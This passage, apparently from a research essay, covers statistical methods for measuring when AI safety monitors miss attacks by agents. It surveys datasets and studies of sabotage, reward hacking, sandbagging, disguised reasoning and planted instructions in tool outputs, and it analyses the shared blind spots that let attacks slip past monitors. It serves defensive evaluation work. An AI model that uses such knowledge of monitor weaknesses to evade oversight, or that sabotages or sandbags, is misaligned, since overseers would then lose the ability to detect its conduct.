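This is a probit regression, which uses the normal curve in place of the logistic one. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) explains how such regressions reproduce d′ and c. In the equation above, a1 is d′ for short transcripts, a2 is the shift in harmless runs' scores when transcripts are long, and a3 is the change in d′. Monitor C has a2 = −0.5 and a3 = 0, while monitor D has a2 = 0 and a3 = −0.5. (Logistic regression usually leads to the same conclusion, but it would give monitor C a small interaction of about 0.25, because the two curves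 have slightly different shapes.)

Only features that harmless runs also have, such as length, the number of steps and whether the reasoning is visible, can shift all scores in this way. Subtlety applies only to attacks in the regression, because a harmless run has no harmful act to rate.

METR set a separate threshold for each pair of monitor and agent. This corrects for agents whose harmless runs all look a little odd, but long and short runs within a pair still share a threshold, so the problem with length remains.

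Changes to a monitor's instructions raise the same question. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether 13 language models refused unsafe requests and answered safe ones under eight families of instructions. The choice of family accounted for 29% of the variation in response bias (c) that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in discriminability (d′). All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering. Refusing requests is a different task from reading transcripts, but monitors show a similar pattern. When Yang and colleagues told monitors to give evidence for their verdicts, the monitors missed fewer safety and permission violations, but false alarms rose sharply, so at least part of the improvement came from flagging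 more readily.

Neither measure works when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth used the usual remedy, a log-linear correction that adds half a flag to each count and one run to each total. The measures also assume that scores for attacks and scores for harmless runs are each normally distributed, with equal spread. If these assumptions are badly wrong, d′ will change with the threshold, and comparing catch rates at several false alarm rates is safer.

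### Few misses, or none

A good monitor misses few attacks, which leaves little to model. If it misses 12 of 500 attacks, we can estimate its average miss rate fairly well but learn very little about how five features affect that rate. The amount of information depends mainly on the number of cases with the rarer outcome, which here is a miss.

Logistic regression fails more obviously when the monitor misses no attacks with a given feature. In an invented set of 100 attacks, the agent's reasoning states the harm outright in 30. The monitor misses none of those 30 and 14 of the other 70. The odds of a miss in the first group are zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Maximum likelihood has no finite estimate for the feature's coefficient, because making it more negative always improves the fit. Statisticians call this separation. Software may give a warning, or it may stop at a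 huge negative coefficient with an even larger standard error.

Separation can occur by chance, so it isn't proof of a strong effect. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), on a method for dose-finding trials, reports 10,000 simulations in which the predictor had no effect. Complete separation still occurred in 18% of samples of 49 observations, 3.4% of samples of 98 and none of 490. Dropping a feature because it causes separation is a poor solution, though, since it could be the best predictor in the data.

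The standard remedy is Firth's correction, which adds a penalty to the quantity that maximum likelihood maximises:

log-likelihood + ½ log |I(b)|

I(b) is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients, and the bars denote its determinant. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards values that keep the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1, which keeps the estimates finite. With one yes-or-no feature, it is equivalent to adding half an attack to each of the four cells of the table. In the example, the estimated miss rates become 0.5/31 = 1.6% and 14.5/71 = 20%, and the odds ratio becomes 0.06 instead of 0.

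Firth's correction improves the coefficient estimates but biases the predicted probabilities. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with 5 events among 100 people without a risk factor and 1 among 5 people with it. The average predicted probability should match the overall rate of 5.7%, but the correction raises it to 6.4% because it in effect adds half an event and half a non-event to each group. One of the paper's solutions keeps the corrected slopes and re-estimates only the intercept, so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. For a monitor that rarely misses attacks, the ordinary Firth estimates are suitable for odds ratios, but a version with this adjustment is better for predicting the probability of a miss.

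Some fitting methods conceal separation. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) studied when chatbots that search the web draw on planted pages. One category in its data had no successes in 135 responses. The data alone would have pushed that category's coefficient towards minus infinity, but the Bayesian fitting method kept it at −4.10, with a 95% interval from −4.61 to −3.58. An interval that narrow gives a false sense of precision, so a researcher should check the raw counts for every category before reading the coefficients.

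When there are no misses, an upper limit on the miss rate is often more useful than a coefficient. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in 60 independent attacks is (1 − p)^60. This equals 5% when p is about 4.9%, which is therefore the 95% upper limit. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same answer. For the example's 30 attacks whose reasoning stated the harm, the limit is about 10%, which is not very reassuring. The same calculation gives an upper limit on the false alarm rate when there are no false alarms.

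### Repeated tasks

That limit requires independent attacks, and few test sets have many of them. METR combined 6 main tasks with 9 side tasks and ran many agents on them. Runs of the same side task are similar, so if the monitor misses one, it will probably miss others.

A rough correction is to divide the number of runs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation between outcomes of runs of the same task. In an invented example, 200 attacks come from 10 side tasks with 20 runs each, and r is 0.3, so the design effect is 6.7. The 200 attacks then give an estimate of the average miss rate about as precise as 30 independent attacks would. For a feature that is the same in every run of a task, such as the time a person would need to complete it, the effective sample size can be as low as the number of tasks.

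One solution is to resample by task. The researcher draws ten tasks at random from the ten, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each task drawn, and fits the regression again. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of each coefficient shows how much it depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. METR resampled individual runs instead, and notes that its error bars don't directly account for the choice of side tasks. They describe what might happen with new runs of the same nine side tasks, and would probably be wider for new tasks. (With only nine or ten tasks, resampling by task gives rough intervals as well, and tends to make them too narrow.)

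Another solution is to give each task its own random intercept, an adjustment to the baseline that the model estimates along with the coefficients. Guerra and colleagues did this for their 56 planted topics, each of which appeared in nine responses. Differences between topics accounted for about 37% of the variation that the features in their model left unexplained, so treating all 504 responses as independent would have made the results look much more certain than they were.

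### Noisy thresholds

METR set its thresholds at a 5% false alarm rate. Even with 120 harmless runs, only about six determined where the threshold fell, so the true false alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

Accounting for uncertainty in the threshold can make confidence intervals much wider. When METR kept the thresholds fixed and resampled only the attacks, its confidence intervals for the share of runs that went uncaught were up to about 10 percentage points wide. When it also resampled the harmless runs and reset the thresholds each time, some intervals were about 50 points wide.

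Testing more attacks doesn't correct an error in the threshold, because the same threshold applies to all of them. With a single threshold, the error mostly changes the regression's intercept. If each monitor has its own threshold, the error can look like a difference in ability between monitors. Estimating the threshold from more harmless runs reduces the error. With 1,200 harmless runs, about 60 would lie above the threshold, and the true false alarm rate would probably be between 4% and 6%.

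### No effect, or an effect too small to detect

With few misses, few tasks and a noisy threshold, many coefficients will not be statistically significant, but those features may still have an effect. Suppose two studies both find no significant effect of length. The 90% confidence interval for the odds ratio per doubling of length is 0.9 to 1.2 in the first study and 0.4 to 3.1 in the second. The first interval rules out any large effect, but the second is so wide that length could still be the most important feature.

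An equivalence test makes this distinction formal. The researcher first decides how large an effect would matter, for instance a doubling or halving of the odds. If the whole 90% interval lies between 0.5 and 2, the test rules out effects of that size or more, with a 5% risk of error. (The interval is 90% because the method makes two one-sided tests, one for each end, at 5% each.)

Guerra and colleagues applied equivalence tests to three factors without significant effects. All three passed with a twofold margin, but only one passed with a 1.5-fold margin, so they conclude that they can rule out large effects but not necessarily smaller ones. Even the claim about large effects needs caution. They compared each category with the average for its factor, so two categories that are each within a factor of two of the average could still differ from each other by up to a factor of four. They also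 estimated uncertainty with a fast approximation of a type that often makes intervals too narrow.

The margin should reflect the miss rates a developer cares about. Doubling the odds raises a 5% miss rate to 9.5% and a 40% miss rate to 57%, so a twofold margin might be acceptable at the lower rate but far too wide at the higher one. The margin should also be fixed before anyone sees the results, because a researcher can always find one wide enough for a feature to pass.

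METR looked for a relationship between how long a task would take a person and how easily a monitor caught the agent, and found no convincing trend. It attributes this to the limits of its set-up, including the small number of tasks. Its result resembles the second invented study more than the first.

### Testing predictions on new tasks

A logistic regression can fit its own data well and still predict badly on new attacks. Puhr and colleagues point out that with maximum likelihood, the average predicted probability always equals the observed miss rate in the data used for fitting, so a match between the two is not evidence that the model predicts well. The researcher has to test the model on attacks that were not used to fit it.

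The runs used to test the model should come from different tasks than the runs used to fit it. If runs of the same side task appear in both sets, a model can do well by learning which tasks are hard, without learning anything about subtlety or length. The usual method is to leave out all runs of one task, fit the model to the rest, predict the runs left out, and repeat for each task. Work on detecting attacks has the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) lists earlier detectors and how they were tested. The developers of one detector grouped the data by user task, while the developers of two others didn't test for any change between the fitting and test data.

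Calibration measures a different aspect of the predictions than log loss does. To check it, the researcher sorts the new attacks into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share the monitor missed. ASTM recommends a similar check for cracks, binned by size. Small bins can mislead, however. If 25 attacks have an average prediction of 22%, the monitor should miss five or six of them, and nine misses would be suspicious but could still be chance.

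Log loss gives a single number for all the predictions:

log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, n is the number of attacks, and a lower log loss is better. If the monitor misses an attack, a prediction of 69% adds 0.37 to the sum and a prediction of 1.3% adds about 4.3, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. When 10% of attacks are misses, predicting 10% for every attack gives a log loss of 0.325, so a model with a higher log loss on new tasks predicts worse than one that ignores the features. AUROC, the measure used for the rated question demands, doesn't measure this. It depends only on how the predictions rank the attacks, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged.

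We can use the same tests to choose between logistic regression and models based on decision trees. A decision tree splits the attacks repeatedly and predicts a miss rate for each final group. For example, it might split first by whether subtlety is at least 2 and then by whether the transcript has more than 30,000 tokens. Random forests average many such trees. Gradient boosting, the method XGBoost uses, adds small trees in sequence, each correcting errors that remain. These methods can find interactions and curved relationships that nobody specified in advance, including the possible peak in misses at moderate levels of disguise.

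Trees need more data, however, and with 12 misses they will mostly fit noise. They also extrapolate poorly. If the longest transcript in the data has 64,000 tokens, a tree predicts the same miss probability for a 500,000-token transcript as for an otherwise identical one of 64,000. Logistic regression extends the fitted slope, which may also be wrong, but the assumption is explicit. A sensible approach is to start with logistic regression and use a tree-based model as a check. If the tree-based model has a clearly lower log loss on new tasks, the regression is probably missing an interaction or a nonlinear term, which the researcher can then add.

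For either type of model, giving misses extra weight in the fitting because they are rare distorts the predicted probabilities. If 10% of attacks are misses and the weights make misses and catches count equally, the predicted odds of a miss rise roughly ninefold, and an attack with a true miss probability of 10% gets a prediction of about 50%. Some of the logistic regressions that detect hijacked agents use similar weights to balance attacks and harmless runs, which can be reasonable when only the ranking matters.

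## Separating the difficulty of attacks from the ability of monitors

A logistic regression can show that a monitor misses many subtle attacks, but not whether another monitor would have caught them. Finding out requires a table showing whether each monitor caught each attack. Psychologists have analysed such tables for decades, with exam questions in place of attacks and students in place of monitors. Their methods, called item response models, jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability.

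### The Rasch model

The simplest item response model is the Rasch model. For monitors, it is:

logit P(monitor j catches attack i) = ability j − difficulty i

This logistic regression predicts catches instead of misses, so a feature that makes attacks harder to catch now lowers the logit. Wilson and De Boeck, in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, compare the student to a hurdler and the questions to hurdles. A hurdler whose ability equals the height of a hurdle clears it half the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the researcher has to fix a zero point, for instance by setting the average difficulty to zero.

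The model makes two strong assumptions, and real monitors can violate both. The first is that if one monitor is better than another on one attack, it is better on every attack, by the same amount on the logit scale. The second is that outcomes are independent given the monitor's ability and the attack's difficulty.

"Ability" here also includes how readily a monitor flags anything, so the monitors in the table need thresholds that give them all the same false alarm rate.

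### Explaining what makes an attack difficult

If five monitors read an attack, the researcher has only five yes-or-no results from which to estimate its difficulty. The estimate will be very rough, and it won't help to forecast misses on a new attack. Fischer addressed the second problem with the linear logistic test model, which builds difficulty from features:

difficulty i = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + remainder i

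Each weight w is the amount that one unit of a feature x adds to the difficulty. Fischer's original model has no remainder, so it assumes that the features explain difficulty completely. *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* includes a version of the model with an error term, which is the remainder.

*Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (Baghaei and Kubinger, 2015) describes Fischer's first application of the model, to a calculus test with 29 questions. Fischer listed eight operations that the questions might require, such as the product rule, and six of them contributed significantly to difficulty. Question difficulties calculated from the operations correlated at 0.87 with those from the Rasch model, so the operations accounted for about three quarters of the variation in difficulty.

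The same approach failed at first on a university statistics exam because the listed operations didn't explain the questions' difficulty well. The fit became adequate only after Kubinger added each question's position in the booklet and the length of its text, neither of which has anything to do with statistics. If a study of monitors leaves much of the attacks' difficulty unexplained, the cause may likewise be something that nobody recorded.

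Leaving out the remainder makes the weights look too precise. Baghaei and Kubinger describe a study of fraction problems with 2,612 students, in which all six features had significant weights. When the researchers instead regressed the difficulty of each question on the features, two of the six were no longer significant, which they attributed to the small number of questions. Having more students can't make up for having few questions, and the same is true of monitors and attacks.

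### A worked example

In this invented example, three monitors set to the same false alarm rate read several hundred runs of each of five side tasks. Each table entry gives the share of runs the monitor caught, with the logit of that share in brackets.

| Side task | Subtle | Disguised | Monitor E | Monitor F | Monitor G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 95% (3.0) | 88% (2.0) | 73% (1.0) |
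| 2 | Yes | No | 82% (1.5) | 62% (0.5) | 38% (−0.5) |
| 3 | No | Yes | 88% (2.0) | 38% (−0.5) | 50% (0.0) |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 62% (0.5) | 12% (−2.0) | 18% (−1.5) |
| 5 | No | No | 73% (1.0) | 50% (0.0) | 27% (−1.0) |

Monitors E and G fit the Rasch model exactly, because their logits differ by 2 in every row, even though the gap in percentage points varies.

Task 2 is subtle and task 1 isn't. All three monitors have logits 1.5 lower on task 2 than on task 1, so subtlety has a weight of 1.5. For monitors E and G, disguise has a weight of 1.0.

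Task 5 has the same recorded features as task 1 but is 2 logits harder for every monitor. No weight on subtlety or disguise can explain this difference, so it goes into the remainders. The developer should read some of task 5's transcripts to see what they have in common. Perhaps the harm happens inside a long table, or in a language other than English.

Monitor F is 1 logit below monitor E on the undisguised tasks but 2.5 below it on the disguised ones. To account for this blind spot, which is specific to monitor F, the model must include a term that lowers monitor F's logit by a further 1.5 when an attack is disguised. Monitor F catches more than monitor G on average (50% against 41%), but monitor G is the better choice for a developer who is mostly worried about disguised attacks.

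### When one coefficient misleads

Some AI systems differ from one another far more than this. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 language models, acting as agents rather than monitors, obeyed a malicious instruction planted in material they read. The wording was always the same, but the instruction appeared either in a tool's output or in the tool's description.

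Moving the instruction from the output to the description lowered the average rate at which models obeyed it from 37.5% to 31.5%, an odds ratio of about 0.8. The same move raised the rate from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, an odds ratio of about 30, and lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1, an odds ratio of 0.06. A single coefficient for location would average out these large, opposite effects and make location look unimportant. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, which model obeyed more often depended on where the instruction was.

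Sakib and colleagues also compared logistic regressions with and without terms for each combination of model and location. If the added terms are useless, the likelihood-ratio statistic (twice the improvement in log-likelihood) should roughly equal the number of added terms. The paper's appendix gives 1351.5 for 26 added terms, but its main text gives 1036.4 for 12, which is the right number of terms for 13 models and two locations. Both statistics are far larger than chance would produce, even though the 6,830 attempts share tasks and so aren't independent.

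The location where a model was weaker on three groups of tasks was also its weaker location on the fourth group in 76.9% of cases. But when Sakib and colleagues predicted a model's weaker location only from models of other families, they did worse than if they had always tested tool outputs. If monitors behave similarly, a developer can learn which attacks a monitor misses from that monitor's past results, but not from those of another company's monitor.

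### Partial pooling

Ten monitors and five features give 50 combinations, and a separate estimate for each would mostly reflect noise. Using one coefficient per feature for all monitors would hide the blind spots of individual monitors. Partial pooling is a compromise that treats the monitor-specific terms as random effects, meaning draws from a common distribution, and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. This pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly where there is least data.

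Suppose a monitor misses 3 of 5 attacks of one kind, and its results on other kinds count as much as ten extra attacks with one miss. The pooled estimate of its miss rate is (3 + 1) / (5 + 10), or 27%, instead of 60%. If the monitor had missed 60 of 100, the pooled estimate would be 61/110, or 55%. Pooling therefore mostly removes an apparent blind spot based on five attacks but preserves one based on a hundred.

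Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present AISI's framework for fitting such models to AI evaluations. In one example, four language models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and two of the models did so at several levels of reasoning effort. The logit of success was the sum of four parts:

- a term for the language model, which plays the role of ability
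- a term for whether the task was easy, medium or hard, which is a feature with a weight
- a term for the individual task, which is the remainder
- a slope for reasoning effort that could differ between language models

The language models solved most tasks either every time or never. An ordinary binomial model predicts fewer of these extreme results, so Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary more from task to task. UK AISI's summary page, *HiBayES*, reports that the beta-binomial model fitted better and that more reasoning effort improved the results of some language models. Data on monitors will probably need similar treatment, because a monitor run ten times on the same transcript may well give the same verdict each time.

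Pooling depends on a prior, an assumption about the spread that the researcher makes before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues compared two language models on four benchmarks, using a prior that gave a 95% probability that the standard deviation between related benchmarks was below about 0.2 logits. At a 10% miss rate, a shift of 0.2 logits changes the rate only to about 8% or 12%. This narrow prior did little harm because each benchmark had hundreds or thousands of questions, so the data outweighed it. In a study with a dozen misses, the same prior would nearly rule out blind spots. A researcher looking for blind spots should use a wider prior and check how much the results depend on that choice.

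Their rule that two systems perform equivalently if the 95% interval for one lies inside the interval for the other also needs caution. A monitor tested on few attacks can have a very wide interval, so it could pass as equivalent to one tested on thousands even if their performance differs. Choosing a margin in advance, as in an equivalence test, avoids this.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with other methods, including resampling whole groups of related results. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Hierarchical estimates were also less biased on question-answering benchmarks. However, some of that stability comes from the prior, and a stable estimate can still be wrong.

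### Monitors tested on different attacks

Tables of monitors' results on attacks often have gaps. A developer may retire an old monitor before collecting new attacks, or some transcripts may be too long for one of the monitors. Comparing simple averages then means comparing monitors on different sets of attacks.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example with two systems. One has an ability of 2.0 and faces only hard items, with an average difficulty of 1.0. The other has an ability of −0.5 and faces only easy items, with an average difficulty of −1.5. Each system's ability exceeds the average difficulty of its items by 1, so both succeed about 73% of the time, despite the large gap in ability.

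Kang then simulated larger comparisons in which the true ranking was known. In one, eight security products faced six types of cyberattack, with a third of the combinations missing. A weak product faced only the easier attacks, and a strong one faced mostly the harder ones. Ranking by averages put the third-best product first and the second-best fifth, and its rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.81. An item response model recovered the true ranking exactly.

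Kang also varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulty across 150 conditions. When difficulty affected which results were missing, the correlation for averages fell as low as 0.24, while the correlation for the item response model stayed above 0.99. When results were missing at random, the lowest correlation for averages was 0.77.

The simulations clearly show that averages can fail, but they are weaker evidence that item response models will correct the problem in real tables. Kang acknowledges generating the data from the same kind of model that was later fitted to them. Every combination Kang included also had at least 100 trials, whereas a real table may have one verdict per monitor and attack. The method also requires groups of monitors to have some attacks in common. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether one group was better or had an easier test.

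The Rasch model corrects for the difficulty of the tasks a monitor has read, but it can't detect a weakness on tasks the monitor hasn't read. In the invented table, suppose monitor F never read the disguised tasks, 3 and 4. It is 1 logit better than monitor G on the other tasks, so the model predicts that it will catch 73% of attacks on task 3 and 38% on task 4. The true figures are 38% and 12%, both lower than monitor G's. Transcripts can be saved, so running the missing combinations of monitor and task usually takes little compute.

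### Misses that monitors share

A developer who runs two monitors and investigates whenever either one flags a transcript will miss only the attacks that both miss. If each monitor misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, they miss 10% together, and the second monitor adds nothing. In general:

joint miss rate = m1m2 + r × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

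Here m1 and m2 are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. With two 10% miss rates this becomes 1% + 9% × r, so a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%. (Two monitors also raise more false alarms. If each has a false alarm rate of 2%, the pair can have up to 4%, and getting back to 2% requires higher thresholds.)

Misses can be correlated just because some attacks are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of all attacks are hard, and each of two monitors misses 42% of the hard ones and 2% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 17.6% of the hard attacks and almost none of the others. They therefore both miss about 3.6% of all attacks, and their misses have a correlation of 0.28. Adding difficulty to the model would remove the correlation, but the developer would still miss 3.6% of attacks.

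Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much this choice of statistical model matters, using 72 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When they accounted only for each language model's overall ability, the models' results appeared strongly correlated. When they also accounted for question difficulty, the correlations shrank sharply and some became slightly negative.

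A second experiment suggests that the language models may share weaknesses that the item response model counted as difficulty. Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple classifiers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which are likely to make similar mistakes. When the researchers fitted the item response model to the forests alone, it showed almost no correlation beyond difficulty, because a question that forests tend to get wrong looks like a hard question when the data include only forests. The correlation among the forests appeared as the researchers added other kinds of classifier, and finally some artificial ones with random results.

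The same could happen with monitors built on one company's language models. If they all overlook harm in long tables, the item response model will give such attacks a high difficulty, and the remainders will include the effect of this shared weakness. A large remainder like the one for task 5 can come from an unrecorded feature that would make the attack hard for any monitor, or from a weakness that these monitors share. More data from the same monitors can't distinguish the two.

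Making the model more complex doesn't help either. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model can explain away any correlation. They recommend using theory to decide what the model should be allowed to explain, trying several reasonable versions, and using a varied set of systems. For monitors, a practical step is to give the attacks with the largest remainders to another developer's monitor or to human reviewers. If they catch most of those attacks, the original monitors share a blind spot, and adding another monitor of the same kind will help much less than adding a different one.

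## What the datasets of attacks contain and leave out

To find out whether monitors miss the same attacks, a researcher has to run them all on the same set. Several public datasets make this possible, but most were built to rank monitors or measure when they raise an alarm, and few include all the data needed to predict misses with a regression.

### The main datasets

AutoMonitor-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, contains pairs of responses to the same task, one misbehaving and one harmless. It has 1,172 responses for safety and permission violations, 962 for flattery and bias, and 876 for gaming the specification. Many are short answers or pieces of code, not long agent runs.

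METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) in 2025 to check the monitors it uses when evaluating models. Its labels mainly cover reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). StepShield, by Felicia and colleagues, contains coding runs labeled with the step where the harm starts. Auditing Sabotage Bench contains machine-learning research projects and altered versions of their code that change the experiment's main finding.

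*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) covers misuse, where a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts or someone plants an instruction in material the agent reads. If the user asked for the harm, the run isn't an attack in the sense used in monitoring research, but the benchmark's design would work for attacks too. SHADE-Arena (2025), an early set of main tasks paired with harmful side tasks, measures how well agents can carry out sabotage.

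| Dataset | Size | Source of the misbehavior | Harmless twin | Check on the labels | Features recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMonitor-Bench | 3,010 responses | Existing harmful answers and insecure code; models given misleading cues | Yes | Human preferences, known correct answers or two annotators | Category, type of task, length, whether reasoning is visible |
| MALT | 10,919 runs, 403 tasks, 21 models | 1,505 runs with instructions to misbehave; about 170 natural cases | No, but it has harmless runs to compare | People reviewed 2,690 runs | Behavior, task, agent, natural or prompted, reasoning if available |
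| StepShield | 9,429 runs, 1,386 of them harmful | Language models told to start the harm at a given step | Yes | A second language model, then some of the authors | Category, number of steps, start of the harm, type of each action |
| Unified misuse benchmark | About 6,200 runs | One language model, continuing prepared requests | Yes, many with the same opening | Labels from earlier datasets, with a blind re-rating | Type of misuse, start of the harm, point where it is carried out |
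| Auditing Sabotage Bench | 9 codebases, each with one or two sabotaged versions | Mostly one researcher, by hand | Yes | Running the experiment | Type of sabotage |

The most obvious gap is subtlety, which Yang and colleagues and Felicia and colleagues rank only by category, not attack by attack.

### What harmless twins add

A harmless twin shows how much a monitor's flags depend on the harm itself. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 attacks, but also flags the twins of 30 of those 90. Something about the task may have triggered the flags in those 30 pairs, and the monitor might have flagged the run whatever the agent did.

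If the monitor returns scores, a researcher can model the difference within each pair:

score(attack) − score(twin) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …

Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a suspicious-sounding request, cancels out. A negative coefficient means the harm raises the score by less when the attack has that feature. Yang and colleagues' monitors return only a yes or no, so analyzing their data requires a logistic regression with a random intercept for each pair. This regression can include the category, the length and whether the reasoning is visible, but not where the misbehavior occurs, because AutoMonitor-Bench doesn't label that.

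Some twins match more closely than others. For flattery and bias, Yang and colleagues kept a case only if a model answered a question correctly and then switched to a wrong answer when they added a cue favouring that wrong answer. This excludes questions the model couldn't answer. A researcher using these pairs should check that the monitor's input includes the cue in both halves, because otherwise the monitor could tell them apart by the cue alone.

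Felicia and colleagues generated each harmful run and its twin separately from the same task description, so even the steps before the harm differ. Pramod and colleagues matched some of their twins more closely. They cut 548 harmful runs at three points each and had the agent refuse from there on, which gave 1,644 twins that are identical to the harmful run up to the cut.

The data on planted instructions contains up to three generated endings for each of 947 unfinished runs. The agent either carries out the harmful instruction and finishes the user's task, carries out the instruction and abandons the task, or ignores the instruction and finishes the task. Comparing the first two endings shows whether finishing the user's task makes the harm easier to miss.

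### Many tasks, but few kinds of attack

MALT's 403 tasks fall into 86 families of similar tasks. That is enough to fit a random intercept for each task and each family, which is barely possible in a test with nine side tasks. But the misbehavior varies much less than the tasks do.

All the prompted sandbagging runs came from one agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR chose it because it followed the instructions most consistently and its developer made the raw reasoning available. A regression therefore can't show whether a monitor misses sandbagging in general or only the way this agent sandbags when told to.

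MALT has 103 unprompted runs with reward hacking. METR's best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking at a 5% false alarm rate, so it would miss about 13 of these runs, too few to estimate the effects of several features. The same calculation for sandbagging gives roughly 330 misses, but nearly all of them come from one agent.

MALT is better suited to studying disguised reasoning. METR produced four edited versions of the reasoning in its runs: a shorter one, a vaguer one, one that mixes languages and one full of irrelevant asides. The actions stay the same, so a regression with a separate intercept for each run can isolate the effect of the wording. This comparison doesn't cover agents that also disguise their actions.

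Combining datasets adds cases but doesn't necessarily separate features that occur together. *RH-Detect* combines 92,761 rows from parts of eleven datasets. In one, all the responses came from o4-mini, without prompting, and a fixed rule labelled them. In another, they all came from Claude Opus 4.5, with prompting, and people checked the labels. If a monitor does worse on the second dataset, the cause could be the agent, the prompting, the labels or the tasks, and more rows from the same two datasets won't show which.

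*RH-Detect* also excludes transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens from its main analysis. This removes 153 of the 572 runs it took from MALT, including about a third of the misbehaving runs but only a fifth of the harmless ones. Any estimate of the effect of length from the remaining runs doesn't cover transcripts above that limit.

### What step labels add

Without step labels, any flag on a harmful run counts as a catch, even if the monitor raised it before anything harmful happened. Felicia and colleagues found that over three quarters of the alerts from one guard that matches code against fixed patterns came before the harm. Counting only whether the guard flagged each run would credit it with a catch rate of 86%.

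With step labels, a researcher can use one row for each step from the start of the harm and model the chance that the monitor raises its first flag there:

logit P(first flag at this step) = a + b × (steps since the harm began) + c1x1 + c2x2 + …

This is a discrete-time hazard model, a method from survival analysis. Each row assumes that the monitor has not yet flagged the run, so runs it flagged before the harm have to be treated separately, as false alarms. A feature with a negative coefficient delays the alarm, and if the delay is long enough, the monitor misses the attack.

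StepShield is particularly useful for questions about timing because its run lengths and harm positions are random, whereas in collected runs, long transcripts may come mostly from hard tasks or from one kind of agent. But StepShield's longest runs have only 20 steps, so the results may not apply to runs of several hundred steps. The attacks also come from only 127 incident patterns, so the researcher should resample by pattern.

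Harm can unfold over several steps. Pramod and colleagues label both the agent's first harmful commitment and the point where it carries out the overall goal. The median gap between the two is 10 messages for split-up requests and 2 for planted instructions, so a monitor that needs a few messages to detect misbehavior has much less time when the instructions are planted.

### Why nine codebases are too few

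Auditing Sabotage Bench has only nine codebases, so it supports almost no inference about which features make a monitor miss sabotage. Suppose four of the codebases share a feature, and a monitor misses the sabotage in those four and catches it in the other five. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven, gives a p-value of 0.8%. A single exception raises the p-value to almost 5%, which is weak evidence if the researcher tried several features. The benchmark is more useful for studying individual failures closely.

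### Errors in the labels

Harmless runs with the label "attack" inflate the miss rate, just as refusals do. With e for the share of supposed attacks that are really harmless, m for the true miss rate and f for the false alarm rate:

measured miss rate = (1 − e) × m + e × (1 − f)

If 5% of the examples labeled as attacks are harmless, a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 2% will appear to miss almost 10% of attacks. About half of these apparent misses are harmless examples that the monitor was right not to flag. That share grows as the monitor improves.

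In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, a judge based on GPT-5 missed 16.7% of the hacks, but all of the missed cases were ambiguous edge cases. Raters would probably call many such cases subtle. A regression could then give subtlety a large coefficient even if the misses only reflected doubtful labels.

Misbehavior mislabeled as harmless distorts the threshold. METR presumed that 8,229 of MALT's runs were harmless without fully reviewing them, and estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong. That is about 490 runs, more than all the natural misbehavior it has confirmed. A monitor that flagged 80% of those 490 runs and no harmless ones would appear to have a false alarm rate of 4.8%. A threshold set on these runs could therefore be much too high, causing the monitor to miss more misbehavior. METR reports its own monitoring results only for runs that people reviewed.

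Papers are sometimes unclear about how thoroughly the labels were checked. The main text of *StepShield* says that experts reviewed every run, but its appendix describes a review of all runs where a second language model disagreed with the label, plus a 20% sample of the rest. Under the second procedure, if the model that generated a run and the model that checked it made the same mistake, a person would see that run only if it was in the sample.

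Correcting one label can also affect others. Pramod and colleagues re-rated where the harm starts in their runs, but their refusal twins still end at the points chosen before the re-rating. Some twins may contain the first harmful step or stop well before it.

MALT labels a run as misbehavior if the agent tried to misbehave, whether or not it succeeded, because METR often couldn't define success. Even if these labels are accurate, measuring the miss rate for successful attacks requires a separate label for the outcome.

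It is better to recheck random samples of both the misses and the catches, without telling the reviewers the monitor's verdicts. Rechecking only the misses is less work, since there are few of them, but it corrects the errors that make the monitor look bad and leaves any errors among the catches.

### Clues that give the answer away

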